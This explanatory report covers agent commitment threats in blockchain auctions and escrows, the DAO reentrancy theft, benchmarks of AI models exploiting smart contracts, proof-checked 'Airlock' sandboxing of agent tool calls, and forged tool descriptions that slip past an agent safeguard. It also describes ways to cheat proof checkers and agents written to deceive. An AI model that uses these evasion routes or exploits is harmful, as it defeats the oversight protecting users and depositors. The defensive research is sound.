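|---|---|---|
| First agent (value 8) | 0 | 4 |
| Second agent (value 10) | 2 | 5 |
| Third agent (value 12) | 4 | 12 |
| Block producer | 16 | about 0 |

The first agent gains by complying, since it would otherwise get nothing. The second would gain 2 for certain by refusing, but complying gives it an even chance of 10, worth 5 on average, so it complies too. In general, the second agent complies when the first values a place at more than half of what the second does. If the first agent valued a place at only 4, the second would refuse, because it could buy one for 4 and gain 6.

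The block producer loses because its income depended on the excluded agent pushing up the price. The attack mostly transfers money, but it also reduces the total gain from 22 to 21, because half the time a place goes to the agent who values it at 8 instead of the one who values it at 10.

The threat here is only to bid normally, so the attacker risks very little if the others don't notice it. The first agent can also lead the attack, with a harsher threat. It commits to bidding just over 10 unless the others comply, although a place is worth only 8 to it. Landis and Schwartzbach state that the attack benefits all the bidders, but one bidder loses in their own example with this leader. With valuations of 3, 6 and 9, the highest bidder would normally gain 6. Under the attack, it gains 4.5 in the lottery if it complies and 3 if the threat is carried out, so it complies and ends up worse off.

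In a larger auction, a few bidders with very high valuations would refuse to enter a lottery. The attacker can win them over by guaranteeing them places. With n bidders, m places and k guaranteed places, the attack works if

(highest valuation left in the lottery − base fee) / (highest valuation that would normally lose) < (n − k)/(n − m).

The published condition is slightly stricter, because it uses the lowest valuation among the k highest bidders rather than the highest one left in the lottery. Ethereum, a large blockchain, destroys the base fee instead of paying it to the block producer, so the attack does not avoid this fee. Landis and Schwartzbach proved that when valuations are spread evenly over a range, the condition almost always holds in large auctions with up to 53% more bidders than places. The attack may fail under heavier congestion, because a place in the lottery is then worth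 less.

Bidders can stop the attack if enough of them commit early to refusing, but an attacker who publishes first still wins. The operator could also run a lottery openly, though it would need to know how much each bidder values a place, and bidders have reasons to lie about that.

### Stopping later sellers from undercutting the first

*Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2024) applies the same idea to attacks on users, who already lose money when block producers front-run them. Competition limits how much producers can take, because a user who finds one too expensive can wait for the next.

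Suppose a trade is worth 100 to a user if it goes into the next block, and loses 10% of its value with each block of delay. That block's producer can charge at most 10, because a free place in the following block would leave the user with 90. The user therefore keeps 90 in equilibrium.

The first producer can remove this limit with a three-branch contract. If any later producer commits to a price below 100, the first producer charges nothing and takes the customer. If all of them commit to 100, and the user commits to paying 100 directly to the first producer, it processes the trade at no further charge. In every other case it charges 100. Later producers cannot win the customer by cutting their price, and the user has no cheaper option, so the first producer takes the full 100.

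Compliance is fragile in this basic form because everyone except the attacker gets zero whether or not they comply. Landis and Schwartzbach suggest small bribes, such as a slight discount for the user and a random prize for one of the compliant producers. The model also assumes that users can choose their producer and see its price, but in practice they can only set the worst price they will accept.

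### How hard the test becomes with more agents

The algorithm for two players avoids building the enlarged tree, which grows very quickly. A player with ten yes-or-no choices has three possible cuts at each, which gives 59,049 combinations, and twenty choices give about 3.5 billion. Each further player who can commit makes the tree exponentially larger.

Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach proved that finding the equilibrium is NP-complete with three players, one commitment and some hidden moves. A fast method for every such game is therefore unlikely, because it would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Their proof turns a logic circuit into a game. The committing player sets the circuit's inputs through its cuts, and the other two players' incentives act as the logic gates. The committing player gets a good payoff only if some setting of the inputs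 makes the circuit output "true", so finding its best commitment requires determining whether such a setting exists. With an unlimited number of committing players, the problem is harder still (PSPACE-hard), even if every move is public.

Landis and Schwartzbach showed that the same difficulty applies to deciding whether a game is resilient. These are worst-case results, and a reviewer can still check a small contract among three or four agents by brute force. For a marketplace with hundreds of agents, certifying resilience in general is infeasible unless the marketplace's rules have some special structure.

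A theorem shows that resilience is downward closed, meaning that a game that withstands commitments by k players also withstands commitments by fewer. If a game passes the test for every order in which all players commit, a reviewer can skip the cases where fewer do. But a game that is safe with one commitment may be unsafe with two, as the first escrow shows.

A three-player game shows why the test has to include the order. Player A chooses left or right. If A chooses left, C picks the outcome, and if A chooses right, B does. The numbers below preserve the preferences that Landis and Schwartzbach specify.

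| Moves | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A left, C left | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| A left, C right | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| A right, B left | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| A right, B right | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Without commitments, A goes right and B goes left, which gives A 3 and B and C 4 each. If A commits first and B second, A can threaten to go left unless B commits to going right. If A carried out the threat, C would choose right and B would get only 1, so B commits to going right and gets 2. C loses the most, dropping from 4 to 1.

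An agent that wants to protect a partner has to commit before the attacker does. If C can commit before the others, it can protect B by promising to go left if A makes the threat. Refusing would then give B a payoff of 3, so B would refuse, and A would get 2 instead of its original 3. A therefore drops the threat. If C commits last, the promise doesn't work, because C can already see whether B has refused, and if B has, C does better by going right. B knows this and gives in to the threat.

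### Why these attacks have remained theoretical

Landis and Schwartzbach considered their attacks impractical on the blockchains they studied. They argued that such profitable attacks would already have wrecked some systems if they were possible, but their technical reasons are more informative. On Ethereum, users must fix a tip when they submit a transaction and cannot make it depend on another contract. It is also hard for a contract to find out whether someone else has deployed a particular contract, and a threat has no effect on an agent that doesn't know about it.

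A well-known theorem in computer science also shows that no general method can decide what an arbitrary program will do. The attacker can largely avoid this problem by writing the exact contract that the target must deploy. The attacker's contract then only has to check, at a deadline, whether the target has published code with the right hash. Landis and Schwartzbach thought more capable blockchains might one day allow the attacks, and feared that the underlying problem was "unfixable".

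Some of these obstacles disappear when AI agents can read each other's commitments. A threat in a negotiation message reaches its target directly, and an agent can check the other side's published program or signed promise against its demands without new blockchain instructions. The attacker still has to make the threat binding, but it does not need a smart contract to do so. Landis and Schwartzbach mention reputation and staked money as alternatives.

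In the first escrow, carrying out the threat costs the seller 70, since it ends at −30 instead of 40. The seller could make the threat credible with a separate deposit of more than 70, which it would forfeit if it delivered to a buyer who refused. Once the buyer has the correct file, it would gain 30 by breaking its promise to complain, so it would have to stake more than 30. These sums are modest for a trade of this size. Better commitment mechanisms therefore make the attacks easier as well as honest trade safer. None of these papers tested whether language models make such threats or give in to them, so the risk from AI agents is an inference from the theory.

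Before negotiations start, an owner can give the agent a public, binding policy of refusing demands that come with a threat. The policy won't deter an attacker who can't see it or who can talk the agent out of it.

### Conditional commitments that help both sides

Making one promise depend on another can also create trust. Gudmundsson and Hougaard study a simpler kind of commitment, which they call a reaction function. It specifies how a player will respond to the others' actions, regardless of what contracts the others have signed. An outcome can occur only if it is consistent with every player's reaction function.

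In the dataset trade without an escrow, the buyer could commit to paying if and only if the seller delivers, and the seller to delivering if and only if the buyer pays. These promises are consistent with both agents performing or with neither performing. Both agents prefer the first outcome, which gives them 50 and 40. Neither can gain by switching to "never perform", because the other would then not perform either. The promises are also safe, meaning that an agent that keeps its promise never ends up with less than the zero it could guarantee itself by staying out.

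Gudmundsson and Hougaard prove that two players can support any outcome that gives each at least what it could guarantee itself alone. To put this into practice, they propose a coordinating contract that collects everyone's reaction functions and deposits, finds a consistent outcome and carries it out. For groups financing a shared project, they recommend that each member match the others' average contribution, rounded down. If one member then pays nothing, the others' contributions also fall to zero, so nobody profits from free-riding.

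However, the theorem for two players covers bad outcomes as well as good ones. In the first escrow, the buyer can guarantee itself 0 by always complaining, and the seller can guarantee itself 40 by always delivering. The forced false dispute gives them 20 and 40, so reaction functions can support it too. The safety condition doesn't exclude it, since neither agent's reaction leaves that agent with less than its guaranteed amount. With four or more players, reaction functions can support every possible outcome. Gudmundsson and Hougaard show that whenever a safe equilibrium exists, there is also a safe one in which no agent could do better without making another worse off. Agents left to write their own reaction functions may settle on a harmful combination, so the coordinating contract should also set these functions, or at least offer a good standard set.

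The definition of a good outcome also depends on who takes part. The bidders in the fee auction cooperate through conditional promises at the block producer's expense.

### Randomised commitments need a margin

Some useful commitments involve chance. Suppose checking a dataset costs the buyer 10, so its agent commits to checking a fraction of deliveries. A seller who cheats gains 100 if the buyer doesn't check and loses its deposit of 30 if it does, while an honest seller gains 40. Cheating and honesty are equally profitable on average when the buyer checks 6 out of every 13 deliveries, or about 46%. Checking less often would make cheating more profitable, and checking more often would waste money, so 46% looks like the best commitment.

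The buyer's commitment is best only if the seller, who does equally well by being honest or cheating, chooses to be honest. The buyer then gains about 45 per trade, but loses about 58 if the seller cheats.

*Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, June 2026) proves that this fragility is the rule. If both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous range, then with probability one the leader has a single best commitment. Either that commitment involves no randomness and the follower has only one best reply, or it is random and unstable, meaning that the follower has another equally good reply that leaves the leader worse off. The paper also shows that the leader's possible loss is rarely negligible, but not that it is usually large. Games in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss are an exception, because an equally good reply for the follower cannot hurt the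 leader. Real contracts do not have random payoffs, but the audit example has the same weakness, because the best checking rate is exactly the one at which the seller is indifferent between its options.

The buyer can fix this by accepting slightly less than the theoretical best. If it checks half of all deliveries, a cheating seller expects 35 instead of 40, and the extra checks cost the buyer about 0.4 per trade. That deters a seller that calculates precisely, but one that misjudges its prospects by more than 5 might still cheat. Checking 60% of deliveries raises this margin from 5 to 18 and leaves the buyer with 44 per trade, about 1.4 less than the theoretical best.

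## Checking contract code and the actions it permits

The threat analysis assumed that a contract's code produces exactly the outcomes in its table. A flaw in the code adds outcomes that the designers never considered, and an attacker can exploit the flaw without breaking any rule that the blockchain enforces. The program runs as written and pays out the money, although nobody who deposited it would have agreed to the result.

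### The DAO theft

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. In spring 2016, thousands of people paid in about $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency, and expected to vote on how the fund invested it. Members who disagreed with the majority could leave and take their share into a new fund. On 17 June, someone used this exit procedure to take about 3.6 million ether, nearly a third of the total, then worth roughly $50 million.

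The procedure moved the member's share out and paid any rewards due before it reduced the member's recorded balance to zero. On Ethereum, a payment to a smart contract runs that contract's code, which can call the paying contract again before the payment has finished. The thief held a stake through a contract that restarted the exit procedure every time a reward payment arrived. This flaw, known as reentrancy, let the thief move the same share out again each time, because the recorded balance had not yet changed.

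An escrow can have the same flaw. Suppose one program holds the money for fifty dataset trades at 160 each and sends refunds before updating its records. A buyer due a refund of 130 could restart the procedure nine times before the update and collect 1,300, of which 1,170 belongs to other people. If the program updates its records first, the buyer's refund already shows as zero when the second request arrives, and the program pays nothing more.

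The DAO's published terms gave the code precedence over any description of it. In an anonymous letter, someone who was supposedly the thief argued that the withdrawals were therefore legitimate. Most Ethereum users disagreed and adopted a new version of the blockchain that returned the money. A security firm had reviewed the code before the launch, and five days before the theft, the company behind the fund announced that a flaw of the kind the thief later exploited put none of the fund's money at risk.

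Reentrancy accounted for only 9% of the 541 attacks from 2020 to 2026 that *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sorted by the flaw in the code. Accounting errors made up 32%, prices that an attacker could manipulate 23%, missing checks on who may do what 18%, and missing checks on inputs 17%. In one case from 2023, a function for destroying tokens did not check whose tokens the caller was destroying, and the attacker made $8.6 million. The median theft brought in $49,000, but the average was $2.1 million because a few thefts were very large. This supports limiting the total money behind one piece of code, as the earlier calculation for shared contracts suggested.

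### What audits and formal proofs can establish

In an audit, people or programs read the code and look for mistakes. An audit can establish that a flaw exists, but a clean report shows only that the reviewers found none. Experts can also disagree about what counts as a flaw. OpenAI built EVMbench, a test of AI systems, from earlier audits. The audit firm OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed the contract flaws included in the test and judged that at least four of those rated "high severity" could not be exploited in practice.

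Much of the risk also lies outside the code that auditors read. Crypto Valley Journal's *OpenZeppelin co-founder calls all of DeFi unsafe* reports that OpenZeppelin divides risk into four layers: contract code, keys and signing, governance and upgrades, and connections to other systems. A classic audit mainly covers contract code. In February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit by compromising a developer's computer and altering the web page where staff approved transfers. KelpDAO lost $292 million because of how its operators had configured a connection between blockchains, although its audited code had no bug.

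Formal verification goes further than an audit by proving mathematically that a program satisfies a precise statement, the specification, in every case that the model of the program covers. How useful the proof is depends on the specification. The flawed escrow described earlier satisfies the specification "no single payment exceeds the balance on record", because each of the ten payments of 130 went out while the record showed 130. A verifier would therefore approve the code even though it allows the theft. The specification "nobody receives more in total than the contract owes them" would expose the flaw, but only if someone thought to include it.

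A complete specification of who may receive what would still allow the forced dispute described earlier, in which the seller makes the buyer complain about correct data, because every payment in that attack is one the escrow is supposed to make. A proof also can't show that the model matches the world. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a study that traced failures in formally verified systems to their specifications and to their interactions with unverified components.

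### How well AI systems exploit contracts

a16z crypto's *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?*, published in spring 2026, asked whether someone without expertise could use an ordinary AI agent to rob a contract. Its researchers, who work for the crypto arm of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, collected 20 past attacks on Ethereum in which the attacker had distorted a price that a contract relied on. They gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.4, the contract's address, standard programming tools and a copy of the blockchain. The agent knew that it was looking for a price manipulation flaw, but not where the flaw was or how to use it. A success was an attack that made more than $100 on the copy.

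The agent succeeded in 10 cases, but the researchers found that it had used a public transaction database to look up the original theft and work from it. The figure therefore measures how well the agent could reconstruct an attack with the answer available, and even then the agent failed half the time. When the researchers cut off all information from after the starting point, it succeeded in 2 cases. The second figure comes closer to measuring unaided ability, though the thefts were public and the model may have read about some of them in training.

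The researchers then wrote procedures for the agent, including a list of attack patterns, a step-by-step method and templates for several scenarios. Successes rose to 14 out of 20. Because the procedures were derived from the same 20 thefts, this 70% success rate is a rough upper limit on what such guidance could achieve and doesn't predict how the agent would do on unfamiliar contracts.

The agent identified the central flaw every time, but sometimes failed to turn it into a profit. In one case, it did not find the strategy of using two cooperating contracts that borrow repeatedly to multiply the gain. In another, it found the right sequence of trades and worked out the limits set by a safeguard, but wrongly concluded that the profit within those limits was too small. When the researchers lowered the required profit from $10,000 to $100, the agent persisted for longer and succeeded more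 often, so some of its failures came from poor estimates of profit rather than a lack of technical skill.

Other tests gave much higher figures. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (February 2026) reported that GPT-5.3-Codex successfully attacked 71.0% of the flawed contracts in its exploit test, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, released about six months earlier. Most of the flaws came from public audit competitions. The contracts ran on an otherwise empty blockchain, whereas many price manipulation attacks depend on loans and trades in several other contracts. According to Cantina's *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security*, the exploit test had only 24 tasks at launch, so each task changes the score by about four percentage points.

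Huang and colleagues tested agents on copies of real blockchains, with the original balances and connected contracts in place. GPT-5.4, the model from the a16z test, scored 43.3% on exploitation and GPT-5.5 scored 43.7%. The score is the average share of the original attacker's profit that the agent reproduced, capped at 100% per case. These figures are consistent with the 2 out of 20 because Huang and colleagues told the agents which function contained the flaw and what type it was, and many of their cases were simpler. When GPT-5.5 had to find the flaw itself, it named the right function in 50.8% of cases.

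Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) most clearly supersedes the a16z test. It used 12 thefts that became public after 1 January 2026, the latest date covered by any tested model's training data, so the models could not have memorised them. The models had to find each flaw as well as exploit it. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in all 12 cases and took $35 million in simulation, about $15 million more than the next-best model. Among Anthropic's models since Claude Opus 4.5, the simulated takings had doubled every 0.7 months.

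Each model had eight attempts per contract. An agent with an independent 10% chance of success on each attempt would succeed at least once 57% of the time. The best of several attempts is still the right measure of the threat, because attackers can rehearse on a private copy of the blockchain as often as they like. But twelve cases are few, and a model that could exploit 78% of such contracts would still succeed on all 12 about one time in twenty.

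Cheng and colleagues did not rerun the 20 price manipulation cases, so how many of them Mythos Preview would solve is unknown. But the a16z finding that agents find flaws but fail to exploit them no longer holds for the best systems. AI companies have released stronger models since May, so designers should treat these results as a minimum estimate of what agents can do.

Attacks have also become cheap enough to try on contracts chosen almost at random. In October 2025, Anthropic ran two older models on 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. Both models found two new flaws and produced attacks worth $3,694. GPT-5's search cost $3,476, or about $1.22 per contract. The profit was tiny, but later models are far more capable. This supports the earlier advice to set deposits as if an attack cost nothing.

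### Using the same systems for defence

The owner of a contract can run these systems too, before the contract holds any money. The owner also knows what the contract is supposed to do, which an attacker has to infer. Yet measured results are weaker for defence than for attack. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reports that the best model on EVMbench found 45.6% of the flaws and the best model at repairs fixed 41.5%. OpenAI noticed that agents sometimes stopped after finding one flaw. Because a single flaw is enough for a theft, an audit has to find them all, so the owner should repeat it after each discovery.

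Agents are much better at repairing a flaw once they know where it is. According to The Decoder, hints about the location raised the success rate of repairs on EVMbench from 39% to 94%, and that of attacks from 63% to 96%. A human auditor who locates a problem can therefore leave much of the repair to an agent, but still has to test the result.

Huang and colleagues tested repaired contracts by replaying the original theft against each one, followed by legitimate transactions from its past. GPT-5.5's repairs stopped the theft in 47.9% of cases, but only 23.4% also let the legitimate transactions through. Gemini 3.1 Pro's repairs stopped 98.9% of the thefts but passed both tests in 1.1% of cases, because the model had mostly disabled functions that honest users needed. A repair like that would protect the dataset escrow from theft but also prevent it from paying anyone.

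Contract code often cannot be repaired after deployment. Only 153 of the 541 contracts were designed to let the owner replace the code. This ability also makes a contract weaker as a commitment mechanism, because the owner can use it to change the terms of the deal.

Manuel Aráoz, a co-founder of OpenZeppelin, argues that AI has made this contest hopeless for defenders, who must fix every flaw while an attacker needs only one. He advises friends and family to withdraw their money from all blockchain-based finance. Crypto Valley Journal reports that specialised AI agents detect 92% of flaws. If a contract has five flaws and the agent has an independent 92% chance of finding each, it still has a 34% chance of missing at least one. Aráoz's argument is weaker for small contracts with few functions, where there is less to miss. An attacker who uses the same model may also overlook the remaining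 flaw. A better model could find it, so owners should repeat the audit whenever one appears.

### Proving each action before it runs

An audit examines the contract's code, but an agent can also do harm through actions that the code permits. It may pay the wrong hotel or send a passport to the wrong address using tools that work correctly. The proof-carrying contracts that Ciliberto and colleagues proposed in October 2026 check each action against the agreement before the agent takes it.

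The parties first write the agreement in a formal language. Its clauses are conditions that must hold at every moment, such as a spending limit, and its goal is the condition for payment. Each tool the agent may use comes with a model, which must list every state a call could lead to, including failures, states in the middle of the call, and changes that other people might cause in the meantime. For example, a model of a booking tool must allow for the hotel charging the card before any confirmation arrives.

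The agent runs inside the Airlock, a sealed environment that holds the money and documents and gives the agent no other way to reach the outside world. To use a tool, the agent submits the call together with a mathematical proof. The Airlock itself writes the statement that the agent must prove. The statement covers every state that fits what the agent can see and satisfies the clauses, and says that from each of them:

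1. the tool's model allows at least one result, and
2. every result that the model allows satisfies the clauses.

Without the first condition, an agent could make a call that the model doesn't cover, because "every allowed result is safe" is true when there are no allowed results. The second condition prevents the agent from relying on luck or on facts hidden from it. For example, if a booking might cost up to 900 euros, the budget must have at least 900 euros left.

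Finding a proof can take a while, and the world changes in the meantime. The Airlock therefore repeats a short control step, which takes a new reading of the situation and can end the contract if waiting longer might break a clause. Each request specifies how many control steps its proof allows for and expires after that number.

The agent has the hard job of finding a proof, for which it can use any AI model or other software. Checking the finished proof is quick. The agent can also choose its own plan, since it has to justify only one call at a time. An ordinary permission system must decide for itself whether to allow a call, so it can only apply rules that a program can evaluate immediately. The Airlock can enforce any condition that the parties can state precisely, provided that the agent can prove that the condition holds.

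### The travel contract

In the travel contract between the family and the agency, the Airlock holds the passport and the agency's fee. The contract sets a 2,000-euro budget, limits who may receive the passport, and requires every booked hotel to have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The ratings come from an expert, here an AI model with fixed instructions that both parties chose when they signed. The goal is a visa and a confirmed room for each of the three nights.

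The agent first asks to book Hotel Belvedere, the one that pays a commission, for 260 euros. The hotel has no rating, so the statement to prove is false and the Airlock rejects the call. The agent then asks for a rating and gets a 5. It asks again, and the Airlock returns the same 5 from its records, so the agent can't keep asking until it gets a better answer. Hotel Aurora gets an 8, and the agent books the first night there for 900 euros. It can divide the remaining 1,100 euros between the other two nights as it likes.

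When a fraudulent email persuades the agent to send the passport to an unfamiliar address, the Airlock rejects the call because the address isn't the consulate's. This check doesn't depend on detecting the fraud. The agent also can't copy the passport into another message, because the Airlock never shows it the contents.

After the rooms are booked, the agent asks for the fee while the visa is still pending. It cannot prove the goal, so it gets nothing. Once the consulate grants the visa, the agent can prove the goal, and the Airlock pays the 300 euros.

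An ordinary program could check all the rules in this example. No proof is needed to add 260 to the amount already spent and compare the total with 2,000. The example shows how the system works, but proofs would be worth the effort only for harder conditions, such as a guarantee about a portfolio whose value may change during a trade.

### What the theorems guarantee

The main theorem is that the clauses hold at every moment from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever requests and proofs the agent submits. This follows because the contract can start only in a state that satisfies the clauses, and every later operation preserves them. The parties prove once, in advance, that the control steps do so. For each call by the agent, the Airlock has already checked a proof that the call preserves the clauses.

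A second theorem shows that a contract that follows the standard template ends in at most one of three ways: it never starts because something was missing, it pays because the goal held, or it terminates for an agreed reason such as a deadline. If the contract has started and has a deadline, payment or termination must begin by then. Further results extend the guarantee from the Airlock's records to the real money and documents, and from one agent to all agents, including malicious ones. Another result shows that developers can verify a payment tool and a booking tool separately and then combine them, as long as neither has effects that the other's model leaves out.

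The guarantees cover safety rather than progress. An honest agent may fail to find a proof in time, and a payment service may fail after receiving the Airlock's instruction to pay. Ciliberto and colleagues give no measurements of how often agents find the proofs they need or what resources this takes.

The system's definitions and proofs are written in Lean, a programming language with a small built-in program that checks mathematical proofs. The paper relies on its code repository to match the checked proofs to its theorems. Checking the proofs rules out gaps in the reasoning from assumptions to conclusions, but it cannot show that a particular Airlock or booking service meets those assumptions.

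The Airlock uses the same checker on proofs from agents that may be dishonest, which is harder than checking a colleague's work. The description of Reservoir's *SafeVerify*, a tool for checking submitted Lean files, lists several ways to cheat a simple check, including adding axioms, tampering with the environment in which the check runs, and exploiting bugs in Lean's proof-writing tools. SafeVerify also serves a marketplace where smart contracts pay rewards for proofs, so a fake proof there could earn money. The Airlock addresses part of this problem by writing the statement itself and refusing any assumption that the contract doesn't allow.

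### What the parties still have to trust

The clauses may not match what the parties meant. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates. Their own travel contract has a similar gap. Three hotels in three different cities would satisfy its goal as written, unless the expert happened to mark them down. They suggest using AI agents to search for results that satisfy the clauses but that nobody would want, and showing these to the parties before they sign.

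The tool models have to cover everything the tools can do. If a hotel can add a fee above the amount in the booking, the records may show 1,950 euros while the family pays 2,100. Part of this risk depends on how the developer writes the tool. The Airlock's payment design records each instruction before sending it, because the payment service might charge the account immediately. The DAO's exit procedure sent the money before recording the withdrawal. But even a correct record limits spending only if the payment service keeps to the maximum in each instruction, and the Airlock can't enforce that.

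The host (the computer and software that run the Airlock) must run the agreed program and keep the agent inside it. The parties can check the program through attestation, which also has weaknesses. If the agent has a second route to the outside world, such as an open network connection, it can act without submitting a proof, and the theorems no longer apply. Many agents also send everything they read to the company that runs their AI model. That company sees the information even if the Airlock checks every tool call, so the parties must decide whether to allow this access.

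The Airlock treats the expert's verdict as the truth, so a hotel could write its description to impress the rating model and the resulting proof would still be valid. Recording the verdict prevents repeated requests on the same evidence, but a hotel can change its photographs and ask again. If each new set of photographs had a 20% chance of reaching a 7, ten sets would give the hotel an 89% chance of reaching it at least once. The contract should therefore limit how often anyone can ask for a new rating. A dataset trade has the same weakness when its goal depends on judging whether the rows are accurate.

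An Airlock would also enforce agreements that harm one of the parties or outsiders. For example, a seller could use an Airlock to bind itself to a threat to deliver a worthless file. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest requiring additional approval for some contracts.

### Forged descriptions of tools

Ciliberto and colleagues assume that the tool models are accurate. In *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts*, Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026) studied what happens when an attacker changes such descriptions, which they call tool contracts. They tested an existing safeguard that reads each tool's requirements, outputs, risk level and required authorisation. The safeguard plans the most efficient route to the user's goal and shows the agent only the next tool on that route. It hides any high-risk tool that lacks authorisation, so the agent can't call that tool even if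 it obeys every malicious instruction.

Suppose the buyer's agent has to summarise a dataset's documentation, and one of its tools sends payments. If an attacker forges the payment tool's description to claim that it needs no preparation and produces the summary, the safeguard ranks it as the best route and offers it to the agent. Relabelling the tool as low-risk isn't enough, because sending a payment doesn't bring the agent any closer to a summary. In the tests, false claims about what a tool needs and produces succeeded for every main high-risk tool, while changing only the risk label or the authorisation requirement never worked. Making the safeguard more averse to risk didn't help, since it ranked the forged tool best at every setting.

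Their defence, ContractGuard, adds three layers of checks between the tool descriptions and the safeguard.

| Attack | Layer that stops it |
|---|---|
| An outsider forges what a tool needs and produces | Accept only descriptions with a trusted signature |
| A trusted supplier's description claims an authorisation that its tool has no right to grant | Compare the description with a trusted copy |
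| A tool with an honest description grants an undeclared authorisation when it runs | Compare the tool's actual output with its description |

The defence needs all three layers. An attacker who combined the last two attacks succeeded every time against the first layer alone and against the first two together, but never against all three. Iyer and Suresh Babu also tried every change to the descriptions that their model allows. The search showed that an earlier version checked who had signed a description but not whether its contents had changed, so an attacker with a trusted signature could delete the authorisation requirement. After they corrected this, no change in the search got through. The basic forgery worked on all six commercially hosted AI models they tested, including Claude Opus 4.8, and the full defence stopped it on all six.

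The search covers only the changes that a small simulation can represent, and the defence relies on a trusted copy of every description. If that copy was wrong from the start, ContractGuard will restore the error. The third layer acts only after the tool has run, so it can discard an undeclared authorisation before the agent uses it for the next step, but it can't recall a payment that has already left the account. The Airlock checks before the payment, using tool models that someone must protect from the same kind of forgery.

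## Checking that an agent runs the program it committed to

The Airlock restrains an agent from outside, whatever program the agent runs. An agent can also commit by publishing the program that will choose its actions, if the other side can understand the program and check that the agent runs it.

### How two programs can cooperate after reading each other

Suppose the buyer and the seller trade the dataset without an escrow. Each acts once, without seeing the other's move. The table shows the buyer's gain first and the seller's second.

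| | Seller delivers | Seller sends nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays | 50, 40 | −100, 100 |
| Buyer keeps the money | 150, −60 | 0, 0 |

In this one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the buyer gains more by keeping the money and the seller gains more by sending nothing, whatever the other does. Both therefore end with zero, although both would prefer an honest trade.

Now suppose each agent submits a program that receives the other program's source code before acting. In Tennenholtz's construction, both submit the same text: "If the other program is identical to this one, perform my side of the trade; otherwise do nothing." The programs match, so the agents trade. If the seller submits anything else, the buyer's program does nothing, and the seller gets at most 0 instead of 40. Likewise, a buyer that submits a different program gets at most 0 instead of 50. Neither agent can gain by changing its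 program, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

A single extra space in one program would prevent this trade. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Let P be the statement "both cooperate". If P has a proof, each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and P is true. The programs' proof system can prove this implication. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P, so two FairBots that search long enough will find a proof.

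No method can check, for every program, that an agent is running the one it committed to, just as no contract can predict what every other contract will do. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that researchers have achieved cooperation through proofs only for agents written in a restricted logical language. When a 2013 tournament let arbitrary programs read each other's code, analysis failed so badly that the top three entrants ignored their opponents' code and played at random.

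A program could instead simulate the other and copy its choice, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. Caspar Oesterheld's 2019 solution is to give each program a small probability, at every level of simulation, of performing its side of the trade without simulating further. If that probability is 5%, the chain stops after 20 levels on average, and both programs trade. A seller that never delivers would gain only 5 on average against such a buyer, compared with 40 from an honest trade.

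### What language models do with readable programs

Language models can estimate what a program will do without proving it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 programs written for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and descriptive class names, and 84% of the time after they replaced every name with a random string.

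Nobody had written these programs to fool a reader. An attacker can privately test dishonest programs on the same model and publish one that the model mistakes for honest. If each program had an independent 12% chance of passing as honest, an attacker who tried ten would have a 72% chance of finding at least one that passed.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents built on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, the agents wrote new programs after seeing their opponents' previous ones, and the new programs could read each other while they ran. In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent scored 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it scored 5 and the other scored 0. In a second game, agents collected coins on a grid and could hurt each other by taking coins of the wrong colour. Some agents had instructions to maximise their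 own payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive when it helped.

Only the deceptive agents often wrote programs designed to mislead, but they did not substantially outperform their opponents. They and the pure payoff maximisers gained only moderately at the cooperative agents' expense. The researchers then simulated a population in which the more successful types became more common. Payoff maximisers took over completely in the coin game. In the prisoner's dilemma, both a cooperative population and a deceptive one were stable, so readable code made cooperation possible but did not guarantee it.

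The programs inspected each other's code most in the first stage and later relied mainly on earlier play. A buyer and seller who meet once have no such history, so the cooperative agents' moderate losses may not carry over to a single deal.

Glass replaced code with short strategies in ordinary English. One player decided whether to share 60 equally or take it all, and Claude Opus 4.6 applied that player's strategy after reading the other player's. Among nine strategies, the winner shared with exactly those that would share with it. The strategy of always taking came last, just behind always sharing. Two other models agreed with at least 96% of the decisions. When two strategies each said "share if the other would share with me", the text allowed both to share or both to take, and the model chose sharing. That outcome depended on the model that interpreted the strategies, so agents that make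 circular promises should specify what happens if each waits for the other. Because the same model read the strategies and carried them out, the experiment could not test broken promises.

### How a published program fails

The simplest attack is to publish one program and run another, which is possible because publication alone is no more binding than a public announcement. Schlegel and Sun list changing the program after inspection among the weaknesses of this kind of commitment.

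A program can also depend on inputs that the reader never sees. If the seller's program releases the dataset after payment "if the delivery service is ready", whoever controls the delivery service can block the release even though the program runs exactly as published. An AI agent's code is often a thin layer around a model, and most of the agent's behaviour comes from the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), hidden instructions and tool results. A company could publish the code and the weights while privately instructing the model never to pay the last instalment, so the commitment has to cover the instructions too.

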